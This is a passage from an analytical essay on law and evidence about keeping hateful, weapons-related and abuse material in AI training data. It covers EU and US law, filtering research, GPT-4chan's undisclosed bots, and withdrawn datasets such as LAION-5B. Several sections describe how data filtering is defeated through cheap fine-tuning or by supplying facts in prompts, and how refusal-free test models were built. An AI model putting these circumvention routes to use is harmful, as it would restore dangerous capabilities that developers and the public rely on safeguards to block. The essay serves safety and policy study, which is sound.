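Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784*, national authorities can order an online host to remove terrorist content within one hour. The regulation applies to content available to the public. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, points out that it exempts content people share privately. It therefore does not restrict a company that trains a classifier on files it keeps to itself, although national criminal law may.

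The regulation matters when a developer uploads a dataset to a public website. Article 1(3) excludes material disseminated for "research purposes" or for "preventing or countering terrorism". The publisher need not be a university or a charity, so a company building a safety model could qualify on either ground. But authorities must assess the "true purpose" of the dissemination, and calling a collection of unedited beheading videos a research dataset would not be enough to prevent its removal. Labels, documentation and a plausible group of users would help to show a real research purpose.

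A developer can also keep a dataset outside the regulation by having a person decide who gets access. According to the preamble, content behind a registration page counts as public only if the site admits users automatically.

Platforms must keep removed terrorist content for six months and might want to train on it, but Article 6 allows them to use it only for complaints, legal reviews, or the "prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of terrorist offences". A classifier that finds propaganda would usually not be detecting such offences, though a platform could argue otherwise, because the regulation defines them as a list of attacks, kidnappings and similar acts, and threats to commit them. The six-month limit also suggests that lawmakers had police evidence in mind rather than a permanent training set.

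### Posts that reveal religion, politics or ethnicity

A developer who may lawfully hold a hateful post must still comply with data protection law if someone could identify its author or target. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even to posts that anyone can read online. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveals a person's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, among other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. Hate speech often reveals the target's religion or ethnicity and the author's political opinions.

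One exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". A user who writes under their own name that they are Muslim has probably done this, but a user has not done so if a stranger reveals their religion to abuse them. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, so a false claim that a named person is Jewish may also be sensitive data. The court also held that when a company gathers data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, even one sensitive item brings the whole collection under the prohibition.

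Another exception allows scientific research under an EU or national law that protects the people concerned. German law, for example, allows researchers to use sensitive data without consent if they need it and their interest substantially outweighs that of the people it describes. The GDPR's preamble counts privately funded research as scientific research, so a company can qualify, but it would struggle to describe the routine training of a commercial chatbot as research.

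A developer can reduce the risk by removing usernames and the names of targets, which a classifier rarely needs, but someone can often still find the original post by searching for its wording. Anonymous forums such as 4chan protect authors better than the people those authors name. Deleting the dataset after training may not end the developer's duties, because the EU's data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

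In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite efforts to keep it out. Developers would generally have to remove any such data they found. The exception would therefore not help developers who include such data deliberately.

### The AI Act's permission to correct bias

The EU's AI Act has a narrower exception that permits the use of sensitive data for one safety purpose. To check whether its hate-speech detector wrongly flags Black users more often than white users, for example, a company needs to know or estimate the race of each post's author, which is sensitive data.

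The original Act dealt with this in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. In July 2026, amendments replaced that paragraph with Article 4a. The law firm Cuatrecasas describes it as a legal basis for using sensitive data "on an exceptional basis" to detect and correct bias. According to another summary, *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of high-risk systems may use the data only where "strictly necessary" for that purpose.

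The company must also meet a list of conditions. As the law firm DLA Piper explains, it must be unable to achieve its aim effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". The remaining conditions, which follow the original Act, require the company to limit further use of the data, secure it, control who sees it, and not pass it to others. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and record why nothing else would have worked.

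These conditions resemble the necessity and containment premises of the inclusion argument. They apply before the company uses the data, whereas the British defence for making abuse images applies at a trial afterwards.

The permission would not cover training a detector on hateful posts merely to make it better at finding abuse, because that is not correcting a bias. It also does not override criminal law. A detector for a social network's comments is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the company could rely on the permission only if the amendments had widened it. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists an "extended legal basis" among the changes that affect both providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system).

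This extension was controversial. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the strict-necessity test and define the permission's scope clearly. The digital rights group EDRi argues in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. These concerns are reasonable, because many companies could describe ordinary product improvement as bias correction. But without some such permission, a company could not easily find out whether its filter was silencing a minority.

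### What filters remove besides hate

Filters have often misclassified minority speech as abuse. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that popular datasets for training hate-speech detectors associated African American English with toxicity. Detectors trained on them were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

Word lists caused similar damage in pretraining data. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a web dataset whose creators had deleted every page containing a word from a list of obscenities and slurs. The list removed about 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in white-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Albert Xu and colleagues reported the same year that several methods of making language models less toxic also made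 them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities.

Filters have particular trouble with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, and with counter-speech, which quotes abuse to condemn it. Using a set of tests called HateCheck (2021), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that detectors often classified both as hateful, apparently because they relied too heavily on individual words.

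Those detectors are now old, but more recent work has found similar problems. In 2024, Rebecca Dorn and colleagues tested five language models on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs, and all five performed very badly when the speaker belonged to the group the slur targets. In 2025, Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters that developers had used. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also left groups that are vulnerable to discrimination less visible in the data. Newer classifiers can consider context better than the simple filters that many pretraining projects still use.

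Heavy filtering can also weaken toxicity detection, as the work of Longpre and colleagues and the later 4chan experiment suggested. But the 4chan experiment used C4 as its clean dataset, which contains few pages with slurs or obscenities in any context. Some of the benefit of adding 4chan posts may have come from restoring those words. Counter-speech and ordinary conversation might have supplied the same words with less hatred, but nobody seems to have tested this.

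Most of these findings support better filtering rather than deliberate inclusion. If a filter deletes a harmless post because its author writes in African American English, the developer should restore that post, but that is no reason to keep a racist reply to it. The case for keeping offensive words is stronger for counter-speech, because a reader cannot understand a condemnation without knowing what it condemns. It is strongest for safety classifiers, which need examples of both reclaimed slurs and attacks, preferably labeled by members of the group concerned.

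### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan is the best-known example of what can go wrong. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model with six billion parameters, on about three and a half years of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The posts came from a public dataset that researchers had compiled to study the board. The model convincingly imitated the board's style, including its racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories.

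Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted more than 30,000 messages on /pol/ over a few days, without telling users that a program wrote them. Some users suspected a bot, while others argued with it. He also published the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets.

Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies continued to circulate elsewhere. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, said the company did not support the experiment and would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of running the bots. The First Amendment would not have prevented an American host from removing the model, because it restricts governments, not private companies.

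Critics objected mainly to the deployment. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said no research ethics board would have approved an experiment on people who had not consented to it. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public letter, signed by hundreds of researchers, condemning Kilcher's conduct. They accepted that someone could have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but saw no justification for releasing the bots.

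Kilcher replied that nobody had shown any actual harm. He argued that users of /pol/ already saw thousands of similar messages every day, and that the model was of little use except for imitating them. He also pointed out that it scored slightly better than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some defenders thought that open access would help researchers study toxic models, and that removing this one set a bad precedent.

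The first reply is somewhat convincing about people who had chosen to read /pol/, but less so about the groups the messages attacked. It also does not address the weights, which anyone could use to post abuse on a forum where it was rare. The TruthfulQA result is weak evidence of a benefit, because a slightly higher score on one test does not make a model safer. Kilcher could also have let researchers study the model without open downloads by approving each user individually.

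Li and colleagues later used 4chan posts to make toxicity easier to suppress, whereas Kilcher released GPT-4chan without trying to suppress what it had learned. His case is therefore a stronger argument against releasing a toxic model than against holding toxic data. It also shows why a law might include a test of a developer's "true purpose", since Kilcher called the bots a prank and would have struggled to claim a research exception for what they posted.

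## Dangerous technical knowledge

A developer in the United States may usually keep a weapons manual or a paper on how a virus spreads, because the First Amendment protects technical information much as it protects offensive opinions. Most such information also has ordinary uses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons. American rules on dangerous pathogens therefore control who may hold the organisms, not who may read about them. In Britain, however, section 58 of the Terrorism Act does restrict practical manuals.

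Technical text may be more dangerous in a model's training data than in a library. A library reader has to find the right papers, understand them and work out what they omit. A model trained on thousands of papers can combine them, explain them to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed. OpenAI rates a model as "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

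### Exceptions in American law

In 1999 Congress passed 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which makes it a crime to teach or distribute information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to. Weapons of mass destruction include chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2332a* explains. The maximum sentence is 20 years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, First Amendment concerns helped delay the law through three Congresses. The law gained support when the Justice Department reported that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available.

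The offence covers companies and internet distribution, but not possession, so a developer can keep a dataset of weapons manuals without breaking this law. Publishing the dataset, or the weights of a model trained on it, would be a crime only if the developer had the criminal intent or knew of a recipient's plans. Knowing that a stranger might misuse a download is probably not enough. A company that runs a chatbot faces more legal risk, because it may learn what a particular user is planning. If its staff read an alert about a planned bombing and let the model keep answering, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew of the plan. No court appears to have decided such a case.

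Information about nuclear weapons is subject to a much stricter law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about designing them, or producing the material for them, as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. This includes designs that someone works out without access to government files. It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country. In 1979 the government used this rule to obtain a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had used largely unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the order was constitutional.

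A leaked nuclear document in a web crawl may still be Restricted Data, because a leak does not declassify it. A developer who recognises one should get advice from the Energy Department before copying it or giving it to annotators. The *Progressive* case suggests that the government might also try to stop the release of a model's weights if the model could combine unclassified facts into something the government considers Restricted Data, even if every document in the dataset was lawful to hold.

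US export controls can apply to information as well as goods. The Commerce Department regulates technology with both civilian and military uses, including some methods of producing pathogens and toxic chemicals, while the State Department regulates military technical data. A company may need a licence to send such information abroad or to show it to a foreign employee in the United States. Both departments largely exempt information that is already public, so a dataset of published papers is normally outside the controls. But a developer who bought a dataset of unpublished production methods to train a classifier could need a licence before letting a French engineer in San Francisco open it.

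Publishing unclassified technology generally takes it outside the Commerce Department's export rules, which helps developers of open-weight models. The State Department maintains that a person needs its approval to make military technical data public for the first time. It is unsettled whether the weights of a model trained on controlled documents are themselves controlled. As with copyright, the answer may depend on how much of a document the model can reproduce.

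The argument for including dangerous technical text in training data depends partly on whether doing so is lawful. In the United States, it is lawful for most technical text from the web. The argument's premises about necessity and containment are harder to defend.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from the training data keeps a model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For safety, they studied "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

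The full filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then judged the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

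The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of the main training data. A weaker version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, on higher-quality text, where it reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Even the classifier discarded a lot of harmless biology. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

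O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version of the test, which required rating each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. These models showed no overall decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

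The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

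The protection failed when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand the abstracts, even though filtering had removed facts about biology. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

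This failure matters most for models that can search the web. A model's explanation can help even a person who can find the right paper, which O'Brien and colleagues underestimate when they point out that such a person may not need the model. Filtering probably protects more against a novice who does not know what to look for than against someone who already has the documents.

The researchers also tried training models on deliberately false biology, hoping to mislead anyone who later tried to extract the truth. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test. They suspect that even false text taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

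O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering worked better here than in the toxicity experiments because technical knowledge consists of precise facts from a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without knowing anything unusual.

### How much protection filtering gives

Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect when they filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained from scratch with and without the material that a classifier had flagged. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, this removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Filtering caused no significant drop on tests of harmless science, mathematics, code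 and prose.

The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge, so the experiment could not show how well the filter would work on a more capable model. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning restored the knowledge. They found that a classifier that does well on artificial examples may not filter real training data well. A large language model sorted the artificial examples best, but adding it as a second check on real data slightly increased the trained model's dangerous knowledge.

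Partial removal may achieve very little. Before training its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the data from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not halved those datasets, and found no substantial difference in biology performance. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of halving data and provides little evidence about removing a subject completely.

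Filters face a harder test in specialised biological models, which learn from protein or genetic sequences. Developers usually release the weights of these models and have sometimes cited filtering as a reason release is safe, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute helped test that claim. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger models became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while their predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

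In the largest model, mutation predictions clearly worsened only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and barely changed for the influenza family. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Collecting the text could be the expensive part, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. Protein sequences are much easier to get because scientists keep them in public databases. Filtering training data therefore protects an open-weight model only as long as the missing data is hard to find.

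### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Some developers want a model with knowledge of dangerous biology for approved users and another without it for the public. Training both from scratch is expensive. Several recent methods instead put the dangerous knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can remove.

Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a model's parameters for biology. Training on biology articles changed only those parameters, and the model processed other articles without using them. Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training removed most of the model's knowledge of biology. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering. It took only 13 million after unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model.

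Reserving removable parameters for dangerous knowledge also handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a dangerous article, the model learns from it like any other. With reserved parameters, much of what the model learns from a missed article still ends up in the removable part, because that part already handles similar text.

Roland and colleagues gave a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off for a particular user. With a module off, the model did about as badly in that subject as one trained on filtered data. This took one training run instead of five. Experiments on models of up to five billion parameters gave similar results. However, Roland and colleagues tested a fine-tuning attack that used only about half a million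 tokens, and they expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge.

Both methods must be used from the start of pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to models that had already been trained and were made of many "experts", or blocks of parameters that each process only some of the text. They added new experts, trained them on hazardous text, and trained the original experts to work without them. With the new experts removed, a version of the open model Qwen3.5 scored 32.4% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 83.2% for the original. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 42.8%, while the score of a version treated with a leading unlearning method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The fine-tuning was not meant to restore weapons knowledge, so a determined attacker might recover more of it.

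All three methods deliberately include dangerous material in training, which makes sense if the developer needs to provide the full model to someone. If the developer needs only the public version, plain filtering gives similar protection without creating a dangerous module that someone could steal, unless the labels are too poor for filtering to work. *DETER* (2026) explores using repeated updates during pretraining to make a subject harder to learn later, without setting aside any removable parts.

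### Reasons for keeping the knowledge

Safety classifiers need some knowledge of a subject to recognise dangerous questions about it. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found that ShieldGemma-9B, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught only 50.9% of prompts that posed a biosecurity risk. Another, Llama-Guard-3-8B, caught 84.5% but also blocked 11.3% of harmless prompts. Tripling the number of parameters in a specialised classifier's underlying model did not improve its performance.

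This supports training classifiers on biology, but it does not show that they need working instructions for a weapon. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. The agency's experts supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations, so it did not need a collection of nuclear secrets.

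Artificial examples can still depend on a model that knows the subject. Chen and colleagues produced theirs by putting questions from WMDP to a version of Claude that lacked the usual refusals. One of their experimental filters used a "canary" model trained on dangerous text, and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. A company that removed this knowledge from all its models might find it harder to build the next filter, which is a reason to keep the knowledge in a small internal tool.

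Defenders have a more direct need for the knowledge. A vaccine researcher may have to ask how a virus escapes immunity, and a security team may have to reproduce an attack before it can fix the flaw. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, recommends removing one category of content from pretraining and opening another to verified scientists with institutional oversight. O'Brien and colleagues suggest providing this access without training the model on the second category. Since a filtered model can use information in its prompt, the provider could connect it to a restricted database when a trusted user logs in. That would weaken the premise that training on harmful content is necessary for many uses, though a model that looks facts up may reason about them less well than one that has learned them.

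### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

Developers have also trained models on dangerous material to find out what an attacker could do with the models. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI made private versions that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

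The extra training improved gpt-oss substantially in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing, but only slightly in cybersecurity. The altered biology version generally scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold. It was somewhat more capable than other open-weight models, but on most of the biology tests at least one of them came close to gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the ordinary model. The company kept the altered versions private.

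Training a model for harm in order to test it has a clear safety benefit, because testing only the released version would miss what people can do with the model after downloading it. The premise that dangerous material is necessary also probably holds better here than for most uses of such material, because refusal rates and harmless proxies do not show how capable a model becomes when someone trains it for harm.

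The result is still an estimate, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might find better data or tools. They did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, and doing so might have made it more dangerous. They also warn against judging each release only by comparison with existing open models. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them seeming to add much risk.

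### Closed, open-weight and test models

The same knowledge creates different risks depending on who has access to the model:

| Model | Main reason to keep the knowledge | Main danger | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Defenders and verified scientists can use it | Jailbreaks and stolen weights | Check users, monitor requests, fix safeguards or withdraw the model |
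| Open-weight | Anyone can study or adapt the full model | Users can remove refusals and monitoring | Very little after release |
| Unreleased test version | It shows what an attacker could achieve | Theft, or misuse by staff | Limit access and delete the model after testing |

The containment premise is hardest to satisfy for open-weight models. Filtering is most useful for these models because it keeps working, at least for a while, after the developer loses control of them. The developer of a closed model can use several safeguards at once, and so has a better case for keeping knowledge that many legitimate users need. The test version is the most dangerous of the three for its size, but only a few people need access to it, usually for a short time.

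### Tiered access to biological data

If an attacker can undo filtering by adding back the missing data, it makes sense to control the most dangerous data at its source. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which would classify each type of pathogen data by how much it could add to a model's dangerous capabilities. They focus on newly created data, which is sensible because nobody can recall sequences that laboratories around the world have already copied.

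Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) report in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data to prevent its misuse in AI. Their proposed tiered system would need a fast exception for emergencies, because scientists most need to share data quickly during an outbreak, when the data may also be most dangerous. Researchers at small or poorly funded institutions might struggle to prove that they should have access.

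Other proposals would also restrict access to the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of NTI, an American security organisation, to set access to each biological AI tool according to its level of risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends a range of access, from open weights, through access for vetted researchers, to use only through the developer's servers. It also recommends leaving restricted pathogen sequences out of training data. These measures matter more for specialised biological models than for chatbots, because a model that predicts protein sequences cannot assess a user's intentions or refuse a request.

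### European and American guidance

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure for the most capable models, but it does not require developers to remove any particular text. Signatories must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and choose safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. An open-weight developer that kept dangerous biology in its training data would therefore have to explain how else it would keep the risk acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act.

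NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 profile on generative AI advises developers to check training data for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other harmful content. A 2025 draft on the misuse of powerful models treats filtering training data as one possible safeguard. Neither document prohibits developers from keeping dangerous material to build a classifier or a test.

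Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers follow such advice. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the large AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about their pretraining, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright. Signatories to the European Code must describe their safeguards to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only when the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

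## Datasets withdrawn after harmful content was found

Most of what outsiders know about harmful material in training data comes from datasets that anyone could download. Three times since 2020, people checking a widely used image dataset have found slurs or abuse images in it, and its distributors have taken files offline. In a fourth case, Amazon searched its own unpublished data. None of these developers had kept the material to make a model safer, so the cases provide little evidence about the benefits of doing so. They provide more evidence about whether harmful material can be contained, because they show what happened afterwards to copies of the data and to the models trained on it.

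### 80 Million Tiny Images

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman introduced 80 Million Tiny Images in 2006 for object recognition research. They took tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and used a program to collect pictures for each one from internet search engines. WordNet contains slurs, so the program collected pictures for those too.

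Nobody seems to have audited the dataset for 14 years. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) then gave counts of the pictures filed under some of the offensive labels. According to VentureBeat, nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". The dataset also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent.

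Nobody could have defended the labels that used slurs as category names as safety data, because they train a model to treat a slur as the correct description of the people in the pictures. The harm is different from that of a racist post in a hate-speech dataset, which an annotator marks as abusive so that a classifier can learn to recognise abuse.

The creators withdrew the dataset within days of press enquiries, apologised, and asked researchers to delete their copies. They did not try to repair it, explaining in a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020) that the 32-by-32-pixel images were often too small for people to recognise and that there were too many to check reliably by hand.

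Complying with the request to delete copies was voluntary, and the request did not cover datasets that others had already derived from the collection. CIFAR-10, one of the most popular test sets in machine learning, is a subset of Tiny Images. Its creators had labelled the pictures independently, so it did not inherit the slurs, and researchers continued to use it. Other withdrawals have also had limited effect. In 2021 Kenny Peng and colleagues found that researchers were still using DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two datasets of people's images withdrawn in 2019, partly through derived versions that remained online.

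### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, compiled LAION-5B from a public web crawl. The dataset contained about 5.85 billion links to captioned images, and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on part of it. LAION ran filters for illegal content before publishing the dataset. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of child sexual abuse material in their datasets as early as 2021.

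David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the LAION-5B dataset in September 2023. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how he compared the images with lists of known CSAM using exact and perceptual hashes. He also used classifiers and searched for images whose embeddings were close to those of known CSAM, which can reveal images not yet on any list. His team did not view the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's hotline for reporting such material, confirmed matches where it could. Thiel found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies validated 1,008.

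LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete it or clean their copies. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from journalists a day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because security researchers usually warn an organisation first so it can act before offenders learn of the problem.

Taking down the links did not remove the images that users had already downloaded. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central body hosts the files.

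Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel also recommended that legitimate websites stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, particularly where it lacked safeguards. One reason was the abuse images in its training data. Thiel thought they probably influenced the model's output, especially where the same victim's picture appeared repeatedly, but he did not claim that they mattered more than the model's ability to combine children with sexual content. The older version was also the most popular one for making explicit pictures.

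The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway ML removed it in August 2024, days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called this a planned retirement of unmaintained models. A report in the AI Incident Database noted that the model was still available on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

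The next day LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links after matching its records against about 16 million hashes from C3P and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus a list from Thiel (LAION, 2024). The matches it reports for the separate lists add up to more than that, 2,861, presumably because some links appeared on more than one list. LAION did not open any of the links and believes many were dead.

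LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to CSAM in the original dataset, but that holds only for material its partners already knew about. LAION also relied on exact hashes, which change completely if someone resizes or re-saves a picture, so an altered copy of a known image could have gone undetected. To reduce that risk, it removed about 65 million more entries that a classifier had scored as very likely to be unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. A second, stricter version removed about 176 million entries in total.

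People who still held the old dataset could compare it with the new one and delete whatever was missing. If only the 2,236 links to suspected CSAM had been removed, the same comparison would have given offenders a list of them. The large number of removals also hid those links among tens of millions of mostly harmless ones.

### NudeNet

Of these cases, NudeNet comes closest to deliberate inclusion of harmful content. Its creators gathered more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image-hosting services and pornography sites to train a nudity classifier, a common tool in content moderation. They wanted sexual images of adults for this protective purpose, but also collected images of children.

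In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) checked the dataset using image matching and manual review. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher.

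Flagged images made up about 0.1% of NudeNet, while validated links made up 0.000017% of LAION-5B. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because C3P used a broader category and checked some images by eye, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of several thousandfold. Developers who deliberately collect sexual images should expect a much higher share of CSAM than those who crawl the web in general, so they need to check more carefully.

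The people who used NudeNet apparently did not check either. The dataset had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works C3P examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. Many researchers may have assumed that a dataset built for moderation and used in other published work had already been reviewed.

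After C3P sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available from Academic Torrents. However, torrent users download files from one another's computers, so removing the images from the site does not delete the copies people already have.

Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of technology, called the problem "largely preventable". He is probably right about the known victims, since hash matching existed long before 2019. Hash matching would not have caught every unknown image. Small research groups cannot always get access to hash lists, but they could have asked a child-protection body to run the check.

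### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000. The article's headline was about AI-generated images flooding the internet, and many readers wrongly concluded that Amazon's products were producing CSAM on an enormous scale. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the newspaper issued a correction a day later, but still described the reports as AI-generated material and attempts to create it.

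In January 2026, Bloomberg found that Amazon's reports came from scans of data it was collecting to train its models. Amazon had reported files whose hashes resembled those of known CSAM, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg article. A company spokesperson said none of the reports involved AI-generated material.

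The confusion arose partly because NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn complained that companies ticked it for different reasons, such as finding an old photograph in training data or catching a user trying to generate a new image. NCMEC replied that Amazon had supplied almost no details, omitting even the file and its hash, so the police could do nothing with the reports.

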